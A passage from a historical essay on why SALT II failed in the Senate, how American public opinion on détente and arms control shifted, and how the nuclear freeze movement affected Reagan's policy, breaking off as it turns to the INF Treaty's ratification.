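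The affair had nothing to do with missile limits, but it took up a month and hurt the treaty. People who thought Moscow was expanding its influence had a new example ninety miles from Florida, and those who doubted American intelligence could ask how the agencies would monitor missiles if they had overlooked a brigade. Church's committee continued to examine Soviet compliance that autumn and heard from American officials who had raised suspected violations of SALT I with Moscow.

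On 4 November Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack made Carter look weak, though Moscow had not organised it. Five days later the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6. Glenn and the Republican leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee, voted against it. The 60 per cent majority was less than the two thirds that the treaty would need in the full Senate, even though its supporters were strongest in this committee.

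The Armed Services Committee had no formal say over the treaty, but it had held its own hearings, and Jackson led the opposition there. On 20 December it voted 10 to 0, with seven members declining to take a position, to adopt a report concluding that the treaty as it stood was not in the country's security interests. Rowny recalled that the report listed more than a dozen serious errors the government would have to correct. Because Democrats were among the members critical of the treaty, the White House could not dismiss the report as a Republican attack.

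Soviet forces moved into Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter wrote to Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, asking him to delay the debate on SALT II because of the invasion. Carter specifically said that he was not withdrawing the treaty, though many accounts say he did. It stayed before the Senate, and he could have asked for a debate later in the year if Soviet behaviour or the politics had changed. Neither changed before he lost the election in November. Both governments nevertheless kept to most of the treaty's limits for several years.

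### Did Carter have the votes?

Early counts showed approval was possible but difficult. In April 1979 Alan Cranston, the Democrat responsible for counting votes in the Senate, found 40 senators firmly in favour and 10 leaning that way. Another 20 were firmly opposed, 10 were leaning against and 20 were undecided. Even if Carter kept all 50 supporters, he needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators, unless he could win over some opponents. Cranston told Time that approval faced "very tough sledding". He also said there would be no contest if Jackson supported the treaty, but almost nobody expected Jackson to do so.

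Supporters and opponents of the treaty remember its chances in late 1979 differently. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview, Rowny said that it had about 55 votes and was "dead in the water" for months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Slocombe writes that Carter was ready to call a vote in late 1979 because he was "cautiously optimistic" of getting the 67 votes needed. The historian Matthew Oyos judges that the outcome was too close to call when the invasion settled it.

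Rowny had campaigned against the treaty and Slocombe had helped to negotiate it, so each remembers a count that suits his side. Both counts could still be roughly accurate. Rowny may have counted only committed senators, while Carter may have included those he expected to win over during the debate. A gap of 12 votes was large, but some senators had good reason to stay undecided until they obtained changes to the resolution of approval or more money for defence. The committee votes make it hard to believe that Carter had 67 secure votes, but they do not prove that he would have lost.

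Two competing explanations for the failure each fit part of this evidence. Platt (1982) describes both in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger held that senators refused the treaty because its terms were bad. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, blamed Soviet conduct abroad. He said SALT was "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region where Soviet and Cuban forces had helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1977 and 1978.

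Kupperman's explanation does not easily account for the senators who might have voted yes. The main terms had been known for nearly two years when Cranston found only 30 of his colleagues opposed to the treaty or leaning against it. If the terms alone had decided the matter, more senators should have made up their minds by then. Brzezinski's explanation accounts for the postponement in January, but Carter had lost Baker and Glenn before the invasion.

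Platt argues that Carter's own political mistakes made the treaty vulnerable to both problems. The administration presented SALT II as a small improvement that would lead to a better SALT III, which drew attention to the treaty's faults and gave arms control supporters little reason to fight for it. Platt names George McGovern and William Proxmire among the senators who might otherwise have been expected to support it. Officials also kept quiet about Soviet concessions until the signing to avoid endangering the talks, so critics had more than two years to describe the treaty first.

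The Carter administration also handled some senators' questions badly. In October 1977 Vance could not answer detailed questions from Jackson's subcommittee, and Sam Nunn, an influential Georgia Democrat, asked who was in charge of the negotiations. That November, Glenn asked for a simple table showing how well the United States could verify each limit. About seven months later, a mid-level official gave him a document that the official's superiors had not endorsed.

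The administration treated Baker even worse. It did not consult him between March and October 1977, while it changed its negotiating position. In 1978 Carter campaigned for Baker's Democratic opponent, who was attacking Baker for supporting Carter's Panama Canal treaties. The next spring Baker offered to act as a go-between with sceptical moderates, but the White House declined. Meanwhile, Vance had agreed to meet Jackson's subcommittee every two weeks, and Carter kept Rowny on the delegation partly to please Jackson, but both Jackson and Rowny still opposed the treaty.

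Platt thought Baker could influence eight to ten moderate Republicans. If Rowny's count of 55 was right and did not include any of them, winning Baker, his group and Glenn would have brought the total to 65 to 67. That calculation is generous because Baker was running for president in 1980, had already angered conservatives over the canal and, as Platt concedes, might have opposed SALT II however Carter treated him. Platt shows that Carter handled important senators badly, but cannot establish how many votes he lost as a result.

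Of the mistakes made, delay had the clearest consequences. In March 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts than Ford and Brezhnev had discussed at Vladivostok, partly to win Jackson's support. Moscow rejected them, and critics later measured every American compromise against that opening offer. Platt believes the two governments nearly finished the treaty in the autumn of 1977. A vote in 1978 would have come before the loss of the monitoring posts in Iran, the brigade affair, the hostage crisis and Afghanistan, though the fighting in the Ogaden and the Panama debate would still have been obstacles.

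Brzezinski said in 1981 that the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty if the negotiators had finished it eight to twelve months earlier. He had contributed to the delay himself by favouring the establishment of full diplomatic relations with China while the SALT talks were still going on, partly to put pressure on Moscow. Vance feared that this would make Soviet leaders less willing to negotiate. Carter announced the step in December 1978. Moscow showed its displeasure by postponing the Vienna summit, which Oyos estimates delayed the treaty by three or four months.

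## Did voters turn against détente, or mainly politicians and experts?

As American voters turned against the Soviet Union in the 1970s, most still supported negotiating with it. When pollsters asked in general terms about an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, 60 to 80 per cent usually supported one. Far fewer people supported SALT II when the question named it, and by the autumn of 1979 at least as many opposed it as supported it.

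Politicians turned against détente before the public did. By March 1973 most of the Senate backed Henry Jackson's trade amendment. That July only 30 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Russia, the lowest figure since 1953 in the series Smith compiled from several survey organisations in *The Polls*.

### Cooler towards Moscow, still in favour of talks

The table combines three of Smith's series. The first comes from people's ratings of how much they liked or disliked Russia. The second is the share who thought the country spent too little on defence, and the third is the share who wanted the government to make a "major effort" to improve relations with Russia.

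| Year | Unfavourable to Russia | Too little on defence | Major effort on relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 30% (July) | 12% (March) | – |
| 1974 | 36% | 18% | 33% |
| 1975 | 36% | 18% | 38% |
| 1976 | 58% | 26% | 37% |
| 1977 | 48% | 25% | 42% |
| 1978 | – | 29% | 42% |
| 1979 | 49% | – | 41% |
| 1980 | 73% | 60% | 47% |

Americans' opinion of Russia worsened sharply between March 1975 and June 1976, a period that included the fall of South Vietnam, the war in Angola and Ronald Reagan's primary campaign. It worsened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the share who wanted a major effort to improve relations rose over the same years. People seem to have seen bad relations as a reason to negotiate.

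Most Americans did not want a larger defence budget until very late. Gallup's *More Americans Say U.S. Spending Too Much on Defense* reports how people answered when asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on defence. In 1969, 8 per cent answered "too little" and 52 per cent "too much". In January 1976, "too much" still led, by 36 per cent to 22 per cent. By January 1981, 51 per cent answered "too little". Smith's figures suggest that much of the change followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By March 1982, the "too little" share in his series had fallen back to 31 per cent.

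Experts as a group did not turn against arms control either. In the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' surveys of 1974, 1978 and 1982, 64 per cent of the public called worldwide arms control a "very important" goal. Among a sample of national leaders, the figure was between 81 and 86 per cent, according to *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral dissertation on arms control and public opinion. Paul Nitze and his allies were therefore a faction of the experts, though an unusually well-organised one.

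On trade, the public was more generous to Moscow than Congress was. In December 1974, the month the Senate adopted Jackson's amendment unanimously, the pollster Louis Harris found that 63 per cent favoured giving the Soviet Union "the same trade treatment that we give other countries", with 24 per cent opposed. In November 1973, when Harris asked about "favored nation status", only 49 per cent agreed. Support for expanding trade in general fell slightly between the two polls, so the plainer wording probably explains most of the increase. But in 1973 more than 80 per cent also wanted an agreement that would let Soviet Jews leave more easily, and Harris did not ask which people would give up if they could not have both.

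### SALT II by name

In 1979 NBC News and the Associated Press asked people whether they favoured a new agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons. In the same surveys, they also asked whether people had heard enough about SALT II to have an opinion and, if so, what it was. Smith and Graham report the results as percentages of everyone interviewed.

| 1979 | Favour a new agreement | Favour SALT II | Oppose SALT II | Not heard enough |
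|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 71 | 13 | 6 | 79 |
| April | 68 | 26 | 7 | 64 |
| July | 65 | 21 | 17 | 58 |
| September | 62 | 20 | 23 | 54 |
| October | – | 25 | 26 | 44 |

Platt describes a "precipitous decline" in these polls, from 72 per cent support for SALT II in April to 43 per cent in September. Those percentages match the table only if they exclude people who had not heard enough about the treaty. Among all adults, support fell by six points while opposition rose by 16. The treaty kept most of its early support but gained almost none as more people formed an opinion. Because each survey interviewed a different sample, the polls cannot show whether some individuals also switched sides.

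The Roper Organization told people about the treaty's limit of 2,250 missiles and bombers and the controversy over it, then asked whether the Senate should vote for the treaty. In late 1978, 42 per cent said yes and 20 per cent said no. By September 1979, opponents led by 39 per cent to 30, and in January 1980 by 42 to 22.

Few people knew much about SALT II. In a CBS/New York Times poll in January 1979, only 23 per cent could name the United States and the Soviet Union as the two countries in the SALT talks, and by November the figure was still only 38 per cent. In March a poll for the Committee on the Present Danger found that 48 per cent wrongly thought the treaty would require both countries to cut military spending.

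Carter's pollster, Patrick Caddell, took the 70 per cent support for an agreement as a sign that the public would back SALT II. Opinion specialists at the State Department warned that people who supported an agreement in general might not support this treaty. The NBC/AP surveys proved the specialists right, but Graham, who worked at the government's arms control agency at the time, says the negotiators ignored them and did not address public opinion until the treaty was nearly finished.

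### How the wording changed the answer

In March 1979 a politician could have found a poll to support almost any claim about the treaty:

- **NBC/AP, on a new agreement to limit nuclear weapons:** 71 per cent in favour, 18 per cent opposed.
- **Gallup, on whether the Senate should ratify SALT II:** 51 per cent in favour and 18 per cent opposed, among the 59 per cent who had heard of the treaty.
- **The Committee on the Present Danger, with a choice of five statements:** 20 per cent supported the treaty and 9 per cent strongly opposed it. Another 42 per cent wanted "more protection for the United States" before they would support it, and 30 per cent did not know enough.

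The committee's list let people favour arms control without favouring this treaty, and many did. The committee then told them that by 1985 Soviet missiles would probably have ten times the American ability to destroy protected military targets. This made 48 per cent more inclined to oppose the treaty and 18 per cent more inclined to support it. The question did not mention American submarines or bombers.

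Opponents made the same complaint about pollsters whose results they disliked. Phyllis Schlafly's *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II* attacked a Harris survey on détente and the treaty. It warned that pollsters can word questions to get the result they want and then publish the answers to create a "bandwagon".

Harris usually read people a statement and asked whether they agreed, a method that tends to produce agreement. In its October 1979 survey, majorities accepted each side's main argument when they heard it alone. Seventy per cent agreed that the Senate should ratify SALT II if military leaders said the United States could monitor a Soviet build-up. But 63 per cent agreed that the Senate should refuse to ratify it unless Soviet combat troops left Cuba, and 58 per cent agreed that the treaty did not adequately protect American security.

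Many Americans distrusted Moscow but still wanted an arms agreement. In the NBC/AP survey of March 1979, 64 per cent said the Russians could not be trusted to keep agreements meant to relax tensions, while 71 per cent wanted a new agreement on nuclear weapons, so at least 35 per cent held both views. These people had good reason to care about verification, and the loss of the listening posts in Iran gave opponents of an agreement a strong argument to use with them. The nuclear freeze later drew similar support, with the same demand for equal and verifiable limits.

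### Why the majority did not count in the Senate

Supporters of the treaty outnumbered opponents for most of the negotiations, but few people cared enough about it to worry senators. When Harris asked in May 1979 which of ten issues was most important for Congress to deal with, inflation came first with 31 per cent, and a SALT agreement got 2 per cent.

A senator could expect to lose few votes overall by voting against the treaty. When the Committee on the Present Danger asked people what they would do if one of their senators voted against it, 61 per cent said it would not make much difference. Another 18 per cent would definitely oppose the senator's re-election or be more inclined to, and 14 per cent would definitely support the senator or lean towards doing so.

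Polls of ordinary voters only partly support the common claim that opponents of arms control care more, know more and vote on the issue. In June 1979, 48 per cent told CBS and the New York Times that they would be more likely to vote for a presidential candidate who supported SALT, and only 17 per cent said they would be less likely. Platt found that the best-informed Americans were among the strongest supporters of arms control in general.

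The difference in commitment was much clearer among activists. Opponents of SALT II had a campaign that Platt says cost millions of dollars. The Federation of American Scientists had helped to organise Americans for SALT, the main citizens' campaign for ratification, which was citing polls showing 70 to 80 per cent support for a new agreement. But *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*, the federation's February 1979 newsletter, admitted that many doves were defending a treaty they "privately consider largely a sham". It also printed the argument that the treaty should be sent back because it would stop almost nothing that either country wanted to build.

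Graham argues that politicians regularly mistake the views of activists for those of the public. During the 1969 debate over missile defence, more people supported the new system than opposed it, but many members of Congress thought the public was against it because they were hearing from so many protesters.

A senator could oppose SALT II without opposing arms control by saying that he wanted a better treaty, and the public found this reasonable. In a November 1980 Harris survey, 64 per cent agreed with President-elect Reagan that the United States should scrap SALT II and negotiate again, and 84 per cent called an agreement to limit nuclear arms vital. Platt cautions that some of those who agreed with Reagan may simply have been rallying to a new president.

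The treaty also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so just over a third could block it, and senators answered to their own states. A typical national poll of 1,500 people included only about 30 from an average state, so Howard Baker could not use it to learn what Tennesseans thought.

### Did leaders move the public?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether the public influences foreign policy at all. Graham describes research by the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who interviewed diplomats and mid-level officials and concluded that public opinion had little direct effect on their decisions. Such interviews can miss the public's influence, because officials may not notice or admit that they ruled out options for being unpopular.

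Graham compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions in four cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, the 1963 test ban, the ABM Treaty and SALT I, and SALT II. He found that policies with at least 70 per cent support usually prevailed, while those with less than half rarely influenced officials. By this rule, support for arms talks was high enough to keep them going, but support for SALT II was too low to get it ratified. The rule is hard to apply, however, when support can be 71 per cent on one question and 20 per cent on another in the same month.

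Graham also tested the common theory that opinions spread from experts to attentive citizens and then to everyone else. If the theory were right, the best-informed people would change their minds first and the rest would follow. In 1969 the small, politically active elite turned against missile defence after congressional hearings, but the general public did not. Graham concluded that most people respond directly to events they see in the news. The exception in his data was Nixon's strongest admirers, about a tenth of the population, who disliked SALT I at first but came to support it once Nixon had made it his policy.

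Platt thought that Jackson, the Committee on the Present Danger and similar critics had changed both elite and popular attitudes to SALT II. Graham compared the trend in opinion before and after these groups began their campaigns, which is a better test. Support for defence spending was already rising before the committee existed, and it rose no faster afterwards. He estimated that the committee reduced support for SALT II by at most ten points, mainly by tying the treaty to existing fears about Soviet strength. This doesn't show that the critics as a whole had little effect, because Jackson's campaign began earlier.

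Smith attributes the 1979 reversal on SALT II both to publicity about Senate opposition and to the Soviet brigade in Cuba. The dates suggest both mattered. In the NBC/AP polls, opposition rose from 7 to 17 per cent between April and July, before the brigade became news. In Roper's polls, the largest increase before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came between the summer and September, when opposition rose from 29 to 39 per cent. Opposition had eased to 35 per cent by early November.

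### Would support have survived a full campaign?

The polls cannot show how opinion would have moved during a long Senate debate. In October 1979, 44 per cent of the public had not heard enough about SALT II to have a view. Opposition had grown by 19 points since April, while support had stayed level. If the undecided had continued to divide the same way, the treaty would have become clearly unpopular.

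But those months included the brigade affair, and Gallup later found support for the treaty growing. Among people who had heard of it, 34 per cent favoured ratification and 35 per cent opposed it in October 1979. A year later, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, supporters led by 39 to 32. Roper still found opponents ahead by ten points in November 1980, so the two pollsters disagreed about which side led.

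Carter was also poorly placed to lead a campaign. Graham cites Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), which found that only popular presidents can shift opinion, and by no more than 10 to 15 points. Carter's approval rating was well below 50 percent when he signed the treaty. His officials' speeches barely mentioned one useful argument, that only the Soviet Union would have to dismantle any launchers. The Joint Chiefs' endorsement might also have helped, since many people told Harris they would follow military leaders on ratification.

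## What did the nuclear freeze movement change?

Most Americans wanted a new nuclear agreement with Moscow in 1979, but few cared enough to put pressure on senators. In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze movement persuaded millions of them to march, sign petitions or vote for one. The movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and it never achieved that. But it alarmed Ronald Reagan's advisers, who softened the way he talked about nuclear war and probably brought forward talks on long-range weapons. It had less effect on military spending, and its influence on later treaties is hard to separate from that of Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

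### One demand for both superpowers

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups, some of which were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she told them most Americans would agree if they asked the same of the Soviet Union. In April 1980, Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that both countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

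Anyone could explain a freeze in a sentence, which was not true of SALT II. Forsberg also thought that existing methods could verify a freeze more easily than the SALT agreements, as Santese (2023) reports in *The SDI*. Under a total ban, any flight test of a new missile would be a violation, so nobody would have to judge whether the missile had grown by more than 5 per cent. A halt to production would be harder to verify, because satellites cannot see inside factories.

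The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) called verification highly difficult, if not impossible. It also argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead and leave Moscow little reason to trade it away. By its count, the Soviet Union had deployed at least 19 new or significantly improved missiles since 1971, compared with three for the United States. Freeze supporters replied that the two arsenals were already roughly equal. The United States still led in long-range warheads in 1980.

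Forsberg wanted the support of "middle-of-the-road citizens". To look respectable, the campaign's organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis, Missouri. Already in November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze had approved it. The historian Henry Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried in the presidential election.

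### From town meetings to a million marchers

Reagan's first year in office gave the campaign much of its strength. In October 1981 he said that a limited nuclear war was possible, apparently meaning one confined to Europe. The following May the press reported that the Pentagon had a plan for fighting a long nuclear war. Reagan also proposed to raise annual defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programmes. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) argues that this budget looked especially bad in a recession that pushed unemployment above 10 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave the administration "ironic credit" for the revolt.

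The movement grew much faster than public support for its proposal. In June 1981, when few people outside the peace groups had heard of the campaign, Gallup found that 72 per cent favoured a US–Soviet agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it. The questions differed, but the results suggest that the campaign mostly organised people who already agreed with it.

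The freeze movement reached many people through institutions they already belonged to. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. Most large religious bodies did too, and in November the Catholic bishops debated a pastoral letter that condemned the arms race and talk of "winnable" nuclear wars. The leaders of Protestant evangelicals, an important group for Reagan, were divided. The preacher Billy Graham spoke for the freeze, while Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, bought newspaper advertisements against it. A poll found that evangelicals supported a freeze by about three to one, much like other Americans.

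On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona. The campaign counted 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against. In California, where Reagan had spoken against it, the freeze won by 52 per cent to 48.

These votes had no legal force. California's measure, for example, told the governor to write to the president and other federal officials. The Heritage Foundation argued that many people had voted to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons. This was probably true of some, since people in 1979 had also liked the idea of an agreement much more than the actual treaty. Still, the close result in California suggests that support shrank when opponents had months to make their case.

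### The freeze in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. It was milder than Forsberg's "Call", which had demanded an immediate halt. It called on the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze and then to negotiate reductions. Within three weeks, Henry Jackson, who had led the opposition to SALT II, submitted a rival resolution with John Warner, a Virginia Republican.

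In June the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze and endorsed Reagan's proposal for reductions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. On 5 August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace that resolution with one that Reagan supported, which called for a freeze only after both sides had made sharp cuts to equal levels.

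The Democrats gained House seats in November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The debate took 42 hours over six days (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*). The resolution was non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a condition that any freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Reagan was expected to veto it if the Senate agreed. Even with that condition, the resolution was seven votes short of the two-thirds House majority needed to override a veto.

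The Senate, however, set aside a freeze amendment from Kennedy by 58 votes to 40 on 31 October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*. Forty votes could have blocked a treaty, but making one would have taken 67 votes and a president willing to agree to it.

### Inside the White House

An unsigned draft from about April 1982, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)*, illustrates what officials feared. Its author expected the movement to grow, put pressure on defence budgets and lead Congress to impose "imprudent" arms proposals. The draft called for a full-time adviser who would report to Reagan and lead a committee including the deputy directors of the FBI and CIA. Private groups would do most of the public campaigning, with White House guidance. The groups to approach included the Committee on the Present Danger, which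 had campaigned against SALT II.

On 22 April William Clark, the national security adviser, urged his colleagues to coordinate their response. He wanted to persuade worried Americans that the administration's policies were the best way to reduce the danger of nuclear war. James Baker, the chief of staff, put David Gergen in charge of publicity and Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, in charge of policy. Officials from several departments met as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. McFarlane later told Wittner that he had sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze.

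The president's aides disagreed about how hard to fight the movement. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, thought they could not neutralise it and should avoid deriding people whose beliefs might be "strongly rooted in the morals of the argument". Baker's assistant, James Cicconi, wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. The August resolution took much the same approach by calling for a freeze after reductions. After the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost ground among Catholics, another memo proposed using abortion to divide the bishops.

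The April draft advised against accusing the movement of communist links without good evidence, because a "witch hunt" would almost certainly fail. But on 11 November 1982 Reagan told reporters that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, and he later cited two *Reader's Digest* articles as sources. An FBI report released in March 1983 found that Moscow did not control or manipulate the movement.

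These documents show that the freeze worried the White House, but they offer much less evidence about whether it changed policy. Peterson argues that officials treated the freeze as an electoral problem and worked harder to limit the political damage than to reduce nuclear weapons.

### Did it change Reagan's policy?

The clearest change was in Reagan's language. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." The timing and the staff memos suggest he was responding to the movement. Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, calls this exaggerated because Reagan was still fighting the freeze.

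Reagan's tone softened unevenly. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech asking evangelicals to oppose the freeze. In January 1984 he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, talking with an American couple about their children. The Senate had rejected the freeze by then, so the movement alone is a weaker explanation for this second change. But Reagan was up for reelection that year, and McFarlane recalled that officials had seen the freeze as a threat to his chances. Reagan had also recently watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed".

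The movement probably also affected the timing of the strategic arms talks, though it did not create the plan for them. Reagan announced his proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) on 9 May 1982, calling for each side to cut its missile warheads by at least a third. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I*, officials had begun recasting SALT as START in the summer of 1981, before the freeze became a national issue.

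But Santese finds that the May speech followed recommendations from the first meeting of the counter-freeze group. In her view, Reagan had to announce his proposal before finishing the military build-up he wanted to negotiate from. Steven Miller had predicted in *Nuclear Arms Control*, an article written before the announcement, that the movement could force the White House into talks sooner than it wished. European governments were also pressing Reagan to negotiate, so the American movement was only one cause of the earlier start.

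The talks opened early, on 29 June 1982, but stopped in November 1983 without an agreement. They resumed as part of wider talks in 1985. Critics suspected that Reagan had designed the proposal to fail, because it focused on land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was stronger.

### The MX and the missile shield

The movement had a brief success over the MX, a new American missile that could carry ten warheads. In December 1982 Congress refused to fund its immediate production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. They also note that Congress had only held the money back. Members of Congress had other reasons to hesitate, including a long argument over where to put the missile.

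In May 1983, a week after the House passed the freeze resolution, Congress authorised money for the missile, which Brent Scowcroft's commission had backed. Maar takes this as proof that many members supported the freeze more in words than in practice. They could vote for the resolution to please the movement and for the missile to avoid looking weak, because the resolution did not stop any weapon.

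Public pressure may also have encouraged the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against missiles. Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, and said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Freeze activists hated the programme, fearing that it would start an arms race in space and break the 1972 ABM Treaty, which barred a national missile defence.

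Santese and Maar both see SDI as partly an attempt to take over the movement's message. The physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence technology would be a "uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. At least one advocate of SDI therefore saw its political use, but the letter does not prove that Reagan announced it for that reason. Missile defence also suited his dislike of relying on the threat of retaliation.

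### Who deserves credit for the treaties?

Wittner makes the largest claim for the movement, arguing that by the early 1990s it had achieved its aims, because the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their arsenals. Maar makes the narrower claim that public pressure forced an administration stalling on arms control to reconsider. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, since it had lost its strength before Reagan's second term, when the main agreements came.

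Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own beliefs. Maar names Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, whose books present Reagan as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons. Good evidence supports this view. In 1945, as an actor, Reagan belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, so he did not get the idea from the freeze. But he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that his predecessors negotiated, and his beliefs alone do not explain why he began to act on them when he did.

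In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner treats this remark as a sign of public pressure, but it also fits Reagan's own views. He already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and political pressure gave him a reason to raise the idea.

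Reagan expected his military build-up to push Moscow to negotiate. The INF Treaty partly supports this view, because the United States gave up missiles that a freeze in 1982 would have stopped it from deploying. But Soviet leaders made no such deal when the first of those missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, and the agreement came only after Gorbachev took office in March 1985.

Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev himself. Gorbachev met Western activists often, and told an American newspaper in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, among others. He had reason to flatter the paper's readers, but the meetings make his claim more believable. This is evidence that Western peace movements in general influenced him, but it is little evidence that the freeze campaign in particular did.

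The evidence that European protesters shaped the INF Treaty is stronger than the evidence that the American campaign did. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan*, an American official told one activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Several officials later said they had expected Moscow to refuse.

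### Why the movement faded

The campaign lost momentum after the Senate vote in October 1983. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that September, which made it harder to argue for trusting Moscow with an agreement. SDI was hard to protest against because it was a research project, with no missiles or bases yet. Reagan's gentler language also reassured some people his earlier remarks had frightened.

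The movement's leaders had avoided a strong central organisation, which helped the movement spread but made it harder to answer the White House. In California, activists resented Harold Willens, a businessman who helped finance the campaign and wanted to run it from Los Angeles. The state campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, which one activist said would have been better spent on local networks that could produce 100 letters to a member of Congress at short notice.

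Many activists then put their hopes in the 1984 election. The Democrats added the freeze to their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it but did not make arms control a central issue. Reagan won 49 states. The economy had recovered and voters had many other reasons to choose him, so the result was not a referendum on the freeze. But it left the movement with an opponent in the White House for four more years.

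Press coverage had fallen sharply by then. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and later asked about SDI instead. In 1987, the year Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the freeze campaign merged with an older disarmament group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy.

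## Why could Reagan win approval of the INF Treaty when Carter could not win it for SALT II?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 the following May. A common explanation is that only a president with Reagan's record of hostility to Moscow could have persuaded conservatives to accept such a deal, and survey experiments and past Senate votes give this some support. But Reagan also had a better treaty than Carter had, a more popular Soviet leader to deal with and an opposition party that favoured arms control.

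### What the treaty required

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles, including those in storage. Time counted 1,752 Soviet missiles and 867 American ones, so Moscow had to give up about twice as many as Washington. SALT II would have required Moscow to dismantle about 250 launchers.

The INF Treaty also provided for on-site inspections, which SALT II had not. Each country could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, American inspectors would also be stationed at the Votkinsk factory that assembled the SS-20, a three-warhead missile the treaty banned. Soviet inspectors would watch a plant in Utah. The Soviet factory also made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the SS-20,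 so Moscow agreed to open SS-25 shelters for American satellites to photograph. A complete ban was also easier to verify than SALT II's numerical limits, an argument Randall Forsberg had made for the freeze.

The treaty was narrow, though. Alan Cranston, who had counted votes for SALT II, said it affected only 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads. It did not cover the heavy Soviet missiles that had worried Paul Nitze and other critics of SALT II.

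Reagan had proposed a similar bargain in November 1981, and Moscow had refused. The Foreign Service Journal (2012), in an account from the American delegation's side, credits Gorbachev with restarting the talks. It also says that "substantial elements" of the Reagan administration had not wanted an agreement that Moscow could accept.

### Conservatives against Reagan

The harshest attacks on the treaty came from people who had supported Reagan for years. In December 1987 Howard Phillips, who led the Conservative Caucus, a pressure group, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda.

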